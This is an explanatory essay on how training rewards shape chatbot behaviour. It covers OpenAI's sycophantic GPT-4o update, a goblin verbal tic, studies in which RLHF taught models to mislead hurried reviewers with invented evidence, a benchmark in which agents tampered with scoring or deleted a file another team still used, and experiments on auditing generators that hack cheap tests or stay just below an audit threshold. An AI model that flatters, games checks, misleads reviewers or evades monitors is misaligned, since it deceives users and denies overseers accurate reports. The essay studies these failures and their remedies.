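OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine what the model learns when the signals conflict.

The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

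To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flattering reply at first scores 0.5 points less than a frank one, and each of three changes improves its relative score by 0.2 points. A developer who tests any one change alone finds the flattering reply still 0.3 points behind, but with all three changes it is 0.1 points ahead.

Suppose also that the reference model flatters in 10% of replies and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.05. The penalised optimum then flatters in 0.03% of replies after a single change and in 45% after all three, an increase that testing the changes one at a time would not reveal.

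A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with a reply, so it is often a useful signal. But OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. People also tend to press the button soon after reading, before they know how the advice will turn out. In its first post-mortem, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

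OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

### OpenAI's explanation and other people's

OpenAI's account of the cause is plausible but provisional. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would test it by showing how much of the flattery remains, but neither post-mortem describes that experiment.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. He also took the second post-mortem to mean that OpenAI had never before used such data as an additional reward. But the first post-mortem describes thumbs feedback as part of how the company normally teaches its models, so only this particular reward signal may have been new.

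*The User Is Always… a Genius!* says the model learned to flatter because of lapses in quality control. Those lapses can explain why a flattering model reached the public, but not why training produced one. The change in the reward is the better candidate for that.

### Why the checks looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The April model generally did well on them. None of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that work part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

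OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the existing model. It recorded thumbs up and down, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

The A/B test result was weak evidence that the model had improved, because training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up and the test partly measured the same thing. A test with ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely and made the case for release look even stronger.

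Expert testers inside OpenAI also talked to the model before launch, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but hadn't explicitly included it in the hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Managers then had to decide whether a few people's unease should outweigh good test results. They launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision. Hands-on testing, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", was the only one of these tests that pointed towards the problem.

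A fault stops a release only if someone can see it, is assigned to look for it, and has the authority to delay the launch. OpenAI's testers could see that something was wrong, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and their doubts didn't block the release.

But letting every doubt block a launch would delay many sound updates. Suppose one update in twenty has a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. About 83% of the updates they delayed would then be sound. Blocking launches could still be a good policy if a delay means a few days of further testing, since the alternative is to let the faulty updates reach hundreds of millions of people. But the rate of false alarms helps explain why a company in a hurry might discount its testers' doubts.

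### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. That gives testers some of the authority they had lacked. For some releases, the company planned to let volunteers try a model early and report problems directly.

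In its first post-mortem, OpenAI also said it was changing the reward, by revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click, because the developer has to wait for the outcome and then work out which replies contributed to it.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic, though this is the company's judgement of its own product. A test for sycophancy is also unlikely to reveal other habits, and a new habit appeared in OpenAI's models later that year.

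### A habit that a program could count

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the cause.

Users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time, and ChatGPT kept using the words.

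A reader can easily miss a habit like this, because a single goblin in a reply is harmless. If the word appears in one reply in a thousand, someone who reads 200 replies has only about a 2% chance of seeing it more than once. A program that searches a million replies will find it about a thousand times, at almost no expense, but someone first has to tell it which word to count.

Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and both staff and users noticed. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in replies to people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Those replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did.

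OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a reward model or an LLM judge produced the signal, but a fixed rule could hardly have graded playfulness.

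The company applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy. But as mentions of the creatures became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to the model carrying a rewarded style over to other situations. Reusing the model's outputs in later fine-tuning can then strengthen the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most references to frogs were legitimate.

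OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees tried that model in Codex, they immediately noticed the goblin references, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people outside the company found and began discussing the instruction before OpenAI published its explanation.

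An instruction like this adds only a few dozen tokens to each request, whereas removing the habit from the model requires more training. But the model still has the habit, and OpenAI even published a command that lets programmers start Codex without the instruction.

The flattering update lasted only a few days, while about four months passed between the first count of goblins and the end of the Nerdy personality. The goblins were at least as easy to see, but they did much less harm and were harder to remove. OpenAI could withdraw one update to GPT-4o and lose little, whereas returning to a model from before GPT-5.1 would have meant giving up all the newer models' other improvements.

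### Wrong answers that reviewers accept

Both habits were visible in the text. Training can also make a model's mistakes harder to see, so even people looking for mistakes may accept them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by today's standards.

In one task, the model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

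For the reading task, the researchers trained one generator against a reward model fitted to people's untimed assessments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human assessments of programs to fit a judge for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest unit tests. This fixed rule was modeled on the practice of the reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The rule's results correlated with a reviewer's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

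Training hardly changed how often the answers were correct. The table shows how the reviewers' verdicts changed. Its last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judge for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
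| Reading, Chatbot Arena judge | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

At an error rate of 58.5%, the reviewers would have done better by tossing a coin.

The reviewers remained careful. The reading group used its full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

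Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a reviewer cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs written after training passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, while earlier ones had usually failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their tests.

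Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The three-minute limit probably matters a great deal, because a passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 English words and takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The researchers didn't test whether people with more time would have resisted the better arguments. But real reviewers are often in a similar hurry. Wen and colleagues note that much of the public feedback on chatbots comes from untrained people who may spend a minute on each judgement.

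More time would also cost more. The researchers paid $3 for a correct verdict in the reading task, so 250 verdicts cost at most $750. At the same hourly rate, 16 minutes per verdict would bring the total to $4,000. Three to five people per question, working without a time limit, produced the answer key for the passages. A developer who wanted that standard for 250 answers might pay $12,000 to $20,000. The expense grows in proportion to the length of the material, so errors are most likely to go unnoticed in long documents and large programs.

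Checks by the developer's own team may not help. Developers often discover a failing model by reading a few of its outputs, but Wen and colleagues point out that developers can be misled in the same way as other people. The researchers also tested an automatic detector, a probe on the model's internal activations. A similar probe had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on the researchers' own model, the probe was little better than guessing.

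### Cheating that is easier to detect

Errors are easier to detect in software, because hidden tests can reveal ones that a reader misses. The programming problems in that experiment had an average of 34 tests each, and running them exposed wrong programs that reviewers had accepted. Most arguments about a long text have no such tests.

Some exploits are also easy to see in the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems in which they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. An LLM judge was highly effective at detecting the unambiguous cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This success doesn't carry over to the errors that misled the students, because a program that merely happens to pass a reviewer's simple tests leaves no direct evidence like an edited test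 file.

More recent figures come from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that began publishing a comparison of current models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's test of reward hacking, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

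| Model | Share of scenarios exploited |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

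The figures measure how often a finished model exploits a flaw in a task, not how far it drifted against a learned judge. They don't show which rewards the developer used or whether true quality fell during training. A model could have one of the lowest rates in the table and still flatter its users, because a storage-clearing task doesn't test whether the model agrees with people's bad ideas.

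## Audits of a generator during training: how often to check, and what to check

OpenAI fixed the flattering GPT-4o after releasing it. An audit during training checks for drift earlier, when the developer can still use the results to change the reward. The developer decides how many outputs to check, which ones, and how to change the reward when one fails.

The ordinary records of a training run can't replace such a check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a fixed checker's complete training record can't reveal the wrong answers it accepts, just as a group of judges can't reveal an error they all share. If the checker accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, the scores, updates and logs are the same whether all 800 are correct or 300 of them are wrong.

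### Measuring unearned score

In economics, rent-seeking means winning favours, for instance from a regulator, without producing anything more valuable. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues compare the generator to a firm and the learned judge to its regulator. They define an answer's rent as the judge's score minus the answer's true quality, with both on a common scale of standard deviations.

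To describe a whole training run, they use the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in quality / gain in score)

Suppose training raises the judge's average score by 2.0 and true quality by 1.2. The index is then 0.4, so 40% of the gain in score wasn't matched by a gain in quality. It would be 1 if quality hadn't changed, and more than 1 if quality had fallen.

Their reinforcement learning experiments used two generators and two small judges, each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. One generator and one judge came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the other two models came from Meta's Llama 3.2 family. The average score from two reward models with 8 billion parameters, the gold judges, stood for true quality. The researchers fitted the small judges to the gold judges' choices, giving the Qwen judge fewer comparisons so that both small judges agreed with the gold judges on 79.8%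 of test pairs. They then trained each generator against each small judge for 600 steps with a light KL penalty, three times per combination.

Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score was unearned. In one run with the Qwen generator and Qwen judge, the capture index was 0.07 at step 50, so the early gains were nearly all real, but the index reached 0.39 by step 600. Quality in that run leveled off at about step 370 while the score kept rising.

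Quality reached a plateau in the other combinations too, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse. Quality did fall further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty than in runs with stronger ones (0.067 against at most 0.007), but there were few runs and the fall was still small.

### What each judge rewarded

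An average can stay level while behaviour changes greatly. The researchers asked the models about each of 300 made-up studies, laws, novels and other things, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest reply would say that the model couldn't verify the item. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Generator and judge | Capture index | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent items |
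|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, Qwen judge | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, Qwen judge | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, Llama judge | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, Llama judge | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen judge scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. The generators trained against it invented details most of the time before training and almost always afterward. The Llama judge rewarded displays of diligence, and the generators trained against it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The two judges were equally accurate on test pairs, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown that they would produce opposite habits.

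The scores before training don't explain every result. The Llama judge initially scored the Llama generator's invented details 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty, yet training made that generator invent less. Perhaps the generator found evasive answers that scored even higher.

Sycophancy did not grow during training. The generators remained about as likely to adopt a wrong answer that a user suggested. Both judges gave about the same score to replies that adopted the wrong answer as to replies that didn't, although the gold judges rated the sycophantic replies 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fault persists when the judge neither penalizes nor rewards it, and grows when the judge rewards it. They expect that sycophancy would grow under a judge that rewards agreement, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up signal.

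The researchers also deleted one feature at a time from finished answers and rescored them. Formatting accounted for 35% of the rent with the Qwen generator and Qwen judge, but at most 4% with the Llama judge, which overrated lists of outside resources instead. A rule against heavy formatting would therefore help with the Qwen judge but do almost nothing with the Llama judge.

A judge from the same model family as the generator scored the generator's answers about 0.1 standard deviations higher than a judge from another family did, but the generator didn't exploit it any more during training.

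### How the audits changed the reward

The audit experiments used the Qwen generator with the Qwen judge. Each answer had a probability p of an audit. An unaudited answer received the judge's score as usual, and an audited one received

reward = quality − F × max(0, rent − τ)

Here the quality values come from the gold judges, F sets the size of the fine, and τ is a tolerance. The researchers set τ so that 90% of the starting models' answers had rent at or below it.

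Suppose the tolerance is 1.0 and the judge gives a score of 2.0 to an answer whose quality is 0.5. The judge overrates the answer by 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the tolerance. Without an audit, the reward is 2.0. With an audit, it is −2.0 if F is 5, −9.5 if F is 20, and −24.5 if F is 50.

This makes it possible to test the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of punishment, in which a fine's deterrent effect depends on its size multiplied by the chance of paying it. Under that theory, an authority could save money by inspecting less and fining more. Wang and colleagues compared three combinations with the same product: a 2% chance with F = 50, a 5% chance with F = 20, and a 20% chance with F = 5.

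Because the gold judges' scores now influenced training, the researchers needed a different measure of success. They had two of Google's Gemma 4 models compare each trained generator's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. The number of audits in the table is calculated from the 307,200 answers that each run produced.

| Audits | Fine, F | Audits per run | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
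| None | – | 0 | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2%, random | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5%, random | 20 | 15,400 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20%, random | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 5%, random | 0 | 15,400 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 25,200 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| All answers | 0 | 307,200 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the probability of an audit (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with large fines barely improved the win rate over no audits. Raising the probability from 2% to 5% added 3.7 points, but raising it from 5% to 20% added only half a point.

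Of the three rates of random auditing, 5% improved the win rate most per audit. It added 0.28 points per thousand audits, compared with 0.10 at 2% and 0.08 at 20%.

The 2% audit rate probably did poorly because the generator learns from small groups of answers. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, so auditing 2% of answers covered at least one answer in only 15% of the groups, while auditing 20% did so in 83%. When a large fine was imposed, it outweighed everything else in the update. The most negative training signal was −28.7 at the 2% rate, compared with −7.5 at the 20% rate and −1.3 without audits.

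The expected fine was the same in all three combinations, but more frequent audits were a stronger deterrent. Above the tolerance, each extra point of unearned score raises the reward by one point only if there is no audit, which happens with probability 1 − p. The expected fine for that extra point is p × F, or one point. On average the generator therefore loses p points for each extra point, which is 0.02 at the lowest audit rate and 0.20 at the highest.

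Part of the benefit may come from the gold scores themselves, because an audit replaces the judge's score with a better one. To measure this, the researchers audited 5% of answers without a fine, which raised the win rate by 1.4 points. Adding the fine raised it by another 2.9 points, so they attribute most of the effect to deterrence. That is reasonable at 5%, but they didn't run the same comparison at 20%. If the benefit of better scores grew in proportion to the number of audits, it would be 5.6 points at 20%, more than the whole 4.8-point improvement.

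### Random and targeted audits

For the targeted audits, Wang and colleagues used the Llama judge to identify suspicious answers. They checked an answer whenever the Qwen judge's score exceeded the Llama judge's by more than a fixed threshold, which they chose so that the rule would select 5% of the starting model's answers.

The two judges disagreed more as the generator changed, so the rule ended up selecting 8.2% of answers. A developer who pays for each audit would have spent 64% more than planned, whereas random audits stay within budget.

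The researchers conclude that random and targeted audits are equally efficient, because each thousand targeted audits added 0.26 points to the win rate, against 0.28 for random audits at 5%. This comparison probably understates the value of targeting. The benefit of random audits flattened after 5%, so running as many random audits as targeted ones would probably have lowered their average gain per thousand. Targeted audits also achieved a higher win rate than random audits at 20%, which used 2.4 times as many checks. But the targeted audits' 2.3-point lead over random audits at 5% has an interval from −1.0 to 5.3, so it may be due to chance.

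The gold judges and the Gemma judges also gave different results for the targeted audits. The gold judges scored the generator trained with these audits no higher than one trained without audits. Its capture index was lower only because the judge's score rose less, so a developer can improve the index without improving the answers.

With a fixed threshold, the generator might also learn to stay just below it. Tax researchers look for this behaviour by comparing the number of people who report an income slightly under a limit with the number a smooth curve predicts. Wang and colleagues did the same with the disagreement between the two judges and found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than the curve predicted (interval 0.1% to 7.5%).

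Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The two excesses differ by 3.6 percentage points (interval −0.2 to 7.6), which is weak evidence of evasion. Large-scale evasion would have lowered the share of answers audited, but that share rose.

### Two remedies without audits

The experiments also included a length penalty and a second judge. The penalty shortened the average answer from 424 tokens to 152 and lowered the win rate to 60.4%. It also raised the capture index to 0.60, because it limited quality more than it limited unearned score.

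The other remedy was to reward the generator with the lower of the Qwen and Llama judges' scores. Answers grew to 728 tokens and the win rate fell to 61.4%, although the capture index fell to 0.22. But the gold judges rated these answers slightly above those from ordinary training, so whether the second judge did harm depends on which models measure quality. Each remedy had only two runs, and no people rated the results.

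### Coding tasks with a cheap test

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of drift in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. Their generators wrote programs, and an automatic test that takes few resources to run decided the reward. This test is a fixed program, so it has a few definite loopholes, whereas a learned judge has many slight preferences. A second test, which takes more resources, can find what the researchers call hacks, which are answers that pass the first test without solving the task.

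One set of tasks came from *Countdown-Code*, a test environment by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026). The generator has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3 and 4. It writes its solution in a file that also contains the target. A correct solution is 2 × 3 × 4, but the generator can cheat by changing the target to 9 and writing 2 + 3 + 4. This passes the simpler test, which uses the target in the file, but not the stricter test, which uses the original numbers and target.

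The other set came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, where the generator could pass by supplying its own test function. Only two of the eight unmodified models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on the countdown game learned to hack. Li and colleagues therefore started with 3- and 4-billion-parameter models that already hacked in about a quarter of their answers, and trained them for another 40 steps.

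### Why a hack gains most when few other answers pass

As in the experiments with LLM judges, the training algorithm GRPO reinforces a passing answer most when few of its siblings (the other answers to the same prompt) also pass. If k of K answers pass the test, each of them gets a normalised reward, or advantage, of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

For a group of 16, the advantage takes these values:

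| Answers that pass | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

Suppose a developer can run only twelve checks and every passing answer is a hack. Checking the one passing answer in each of twelve groups would find hacks with a total advantage of 45, compared with 6.7 for checking all twelve passing answers in a single group.

Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups in order of how many answers passed the cheap test, starting with the fewest, until they have checked a set share of the passing answers. They proved that this order is the best among rules that use only the number of passes, provided that checking an answer is no more valuable in groups with more passes. This condition could fail if hacking is already so common that most hacks are in groups where nearly every answer passes.

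### Why a caught hack needs a negative push

Giving a caught hack the same reward as a failed answer may not discourage hacking. In the LeetCode tasks, a pass earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5. Suppose a group has four hacks and twelve failures. If the audit lowers all four hacks to 0.5, every answer in the group has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Meanwhile, hacks in unaudited groups still earn 3.5, and training keeps reinforcing them.

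Li and colleagues instead gave a caught hack a reward of −2.5, which is as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it. Before the audit, the group's average reward is 1.25, with each hack 2.25 above it and each failure 0.75 below. After the audit, the average is −0.25, with each hack 2.25 below it and each failure 0.75 above. The update therefore pushes the generator away from hacking just as strongly as it would have pushed it towards hacking without the audit.

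In runs where every step included an audit of the eight groups with the fewest passes, the reward for a caught hack made a large difference. With a reward of 0.5, 46% of answers were still hacks in the last ten steps, close to the 53% in a run without audits. With a reward of −2.5, hacks almost disappeared (0.04%).

### Fewer checks for a similar result

On the LeetCode tasks, with an audit budget of a third of the passing answers, the rule reduced hacking to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing whole groups at random, with the same penalty and the same share of passing answers, left 36% to 52% of answers as hacks. Auditing single answers at random left 46% to 56% as hacks.

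The sorted rule also needed about half as many checks as the random rules, because each rule checks a fixed share of the passing answers and fewer answers passed once the hacks had gone.

In the countdown game, the researchers set the rule's budget at 28% of passing answers. It used 1,403 checks, compared with 5,089 for an audit of every passing answer. Over three runs, accuracy on new problems with the rule stayed within about two points of accuracy with the full audit.

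An audit budget can also be too small to prevent hacking. On LeetCode, checking 20% of passing answers eliminated nearly all hacking, but checking 10% left it above 40%. Li and colleagues tried to predict such outcomes before training by calculating whether the audited updates would increase or reduce hacking on average. This correctly predicted whether hacking would persist in 33 of 39 runs. The calculation requires expensive checks on about a thousand prompts, but it could save a developer from paying for a whole run of audits that are too few to work.

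### Why random checks helped in one study and failed in the other

Wang and colleagues found random audits useful, while Li and colleagues found that such audits let hacking spread. The findings differ partly because the two groups measured success differently. Random audits at 5% raised the win rate by four points, but a fifth of the gain in score still didn't reflect real improvement. This partial improvement would count as a failure in a test of whether a particular hack disappears.

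The size of the penalty also matters. With a third of passing answers audited at random, a hack on LeetCode earned −2.5 a third of the time and 3.5 otherwise. The average of 1.5 was still higher than the 0.5 earned by an honest failure. In the rent experiments, the penalty was just large enough that adding unearned score above the tolerance slightly lowered the average reward. In Moya and colleagues' theory, audits likewise work only if the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors.

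By this arithmetic, a penalty below −5.5 would have removed the incentive to hack on LeetCode. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so no answer in a group of 16 can have an advantage below −3.75, however large the penalty. A huge penalty on one hack also raises the advantages of the other answers in the group, including any hacks the audit missed. At a 40% audit rate with a penalty of −11.5, auditing random groups failed in both runs, and auditing random single answers worked in one of two runs. The rent experiments left out this division, so their fines kept their full size.

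Random audits can work with GRPO if the developer enlarges the correction after this division. Li and colleagues audited a random third of the groups and roughly tripled each correction to account for the groups they skipped. Hacking on LeetCode fell below 2% in two runs and to 3.4% in another. A similar correction also reduced hacking in the countdown game, but the generators' success rate on new problems was 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with the sorted rule. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the noise from making large corrections to a few random groups.

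Moya and colleagues also had success with random audits, on a task in which a small model replaced the digits in a sequence. A partial check looked only at the last two digits. Without audits, it accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Randomly auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised this to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% with full audits. Their method also separately discourages the errors that the audits find. An adapted version did badly in the countdown game, where hacks rose to 65% of answers, so the method's success may depend on the task.

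### When the auditors are people

Both main studies used automatic auditors that answered immediately. Wang and colleagues needed about 26 audits per step at the 5% rate, and each step took less than a minute. If people did the audits instead and took three minutes per answer, a run would require 768 hours of reviewing, or about $13,800 at $18 an hour. Even with 26 reviewers working at once, each step would take three minutes longer, adding 30 hours to a run that otherwise took about eight.

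People may also not check as carefully as the experiments assume. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses inspection games, in which an inspector chooses how often to check and each check lowers the inspector's payoff. Suppose a cheater gains one point if nobody checks and loses F points otherwise. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of a check exceeds 1/(1 + F), which is 20% for a penalty of 4 points and 5% for a penalty of 19. A larger penalty lets the inspector check less often, and in the game's equilibrium it doesn't reduce cheating. In laboratory experiments with people, inspections did fall as penalties rose, although offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. A developer who relies on human auditors may have to set how often they check rather than let them decide.

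Reviewers' mistakes matter more. Even if reviewers check every LeetCode answer, a hack that they catch with probability d earns 3.5 − 6d on average. They must catch more than half of the hacks to bring this below the 0.5 that an honest failure earns. In the reading experiment described earlier, people accepted 65% of the trained model's wrong answers. If reviewers missed hacks at the same rate, a hack would earn 1.4 on average, and training would still favour it over an honest failure.

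False alarms would also do harm. Suppose 30 of 100 audited answers are hacks, and reviewers catch 80% of the hacks but wrongly flag 10% of the good answers. They would penalise 24 hacks and seven good answers, so nearly a quarter of the penalties would discourage good work. When fines are based on a reviewer's rating, larger fines also magnify the reviewer's errors. Once an answer is over the tolerance, underrating it by half a point adds 25 points to its fine at F = 50 but only 2.5 at F = 5. This is another reason to prefer small fines when people do the checking, although small fines require more checks.

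A checker's errors can do more damage when they follow a pattern than when they are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using a checker to which they had added errors. With random errors, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The overall error rate at the start of training didn't predict which outcome would occur.

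These errors affected the main reward, not an audit, but human reviewers' errors may have similar effects. Occasional slips by tired reviewers should mostly slow training down. If many reviewers share a mistaken belief, such as that detailed answers are accurate, the generator could learn to exploit it. Training against any monitor can also make the monitor less informative, because the generator may learn to produce bad outputs that the monitor doesn't flag.

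A developer could instead put the reviewers' time into a better judge. Wang and colleagues found that fitting the judges to 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 lowered the average capture index from 0.42 to 0.25 in best-of-64 tests. The 5% audits used about as many judgements as the extra 15,000 comparisons and lowered the index by a similar amount, from 0.41 to 0.21. The two results come from different methods of optimisation, so they are only roughly comparable. But people can make the comparisons before training starts, so expensive hardware doesn't sit idle while they work.
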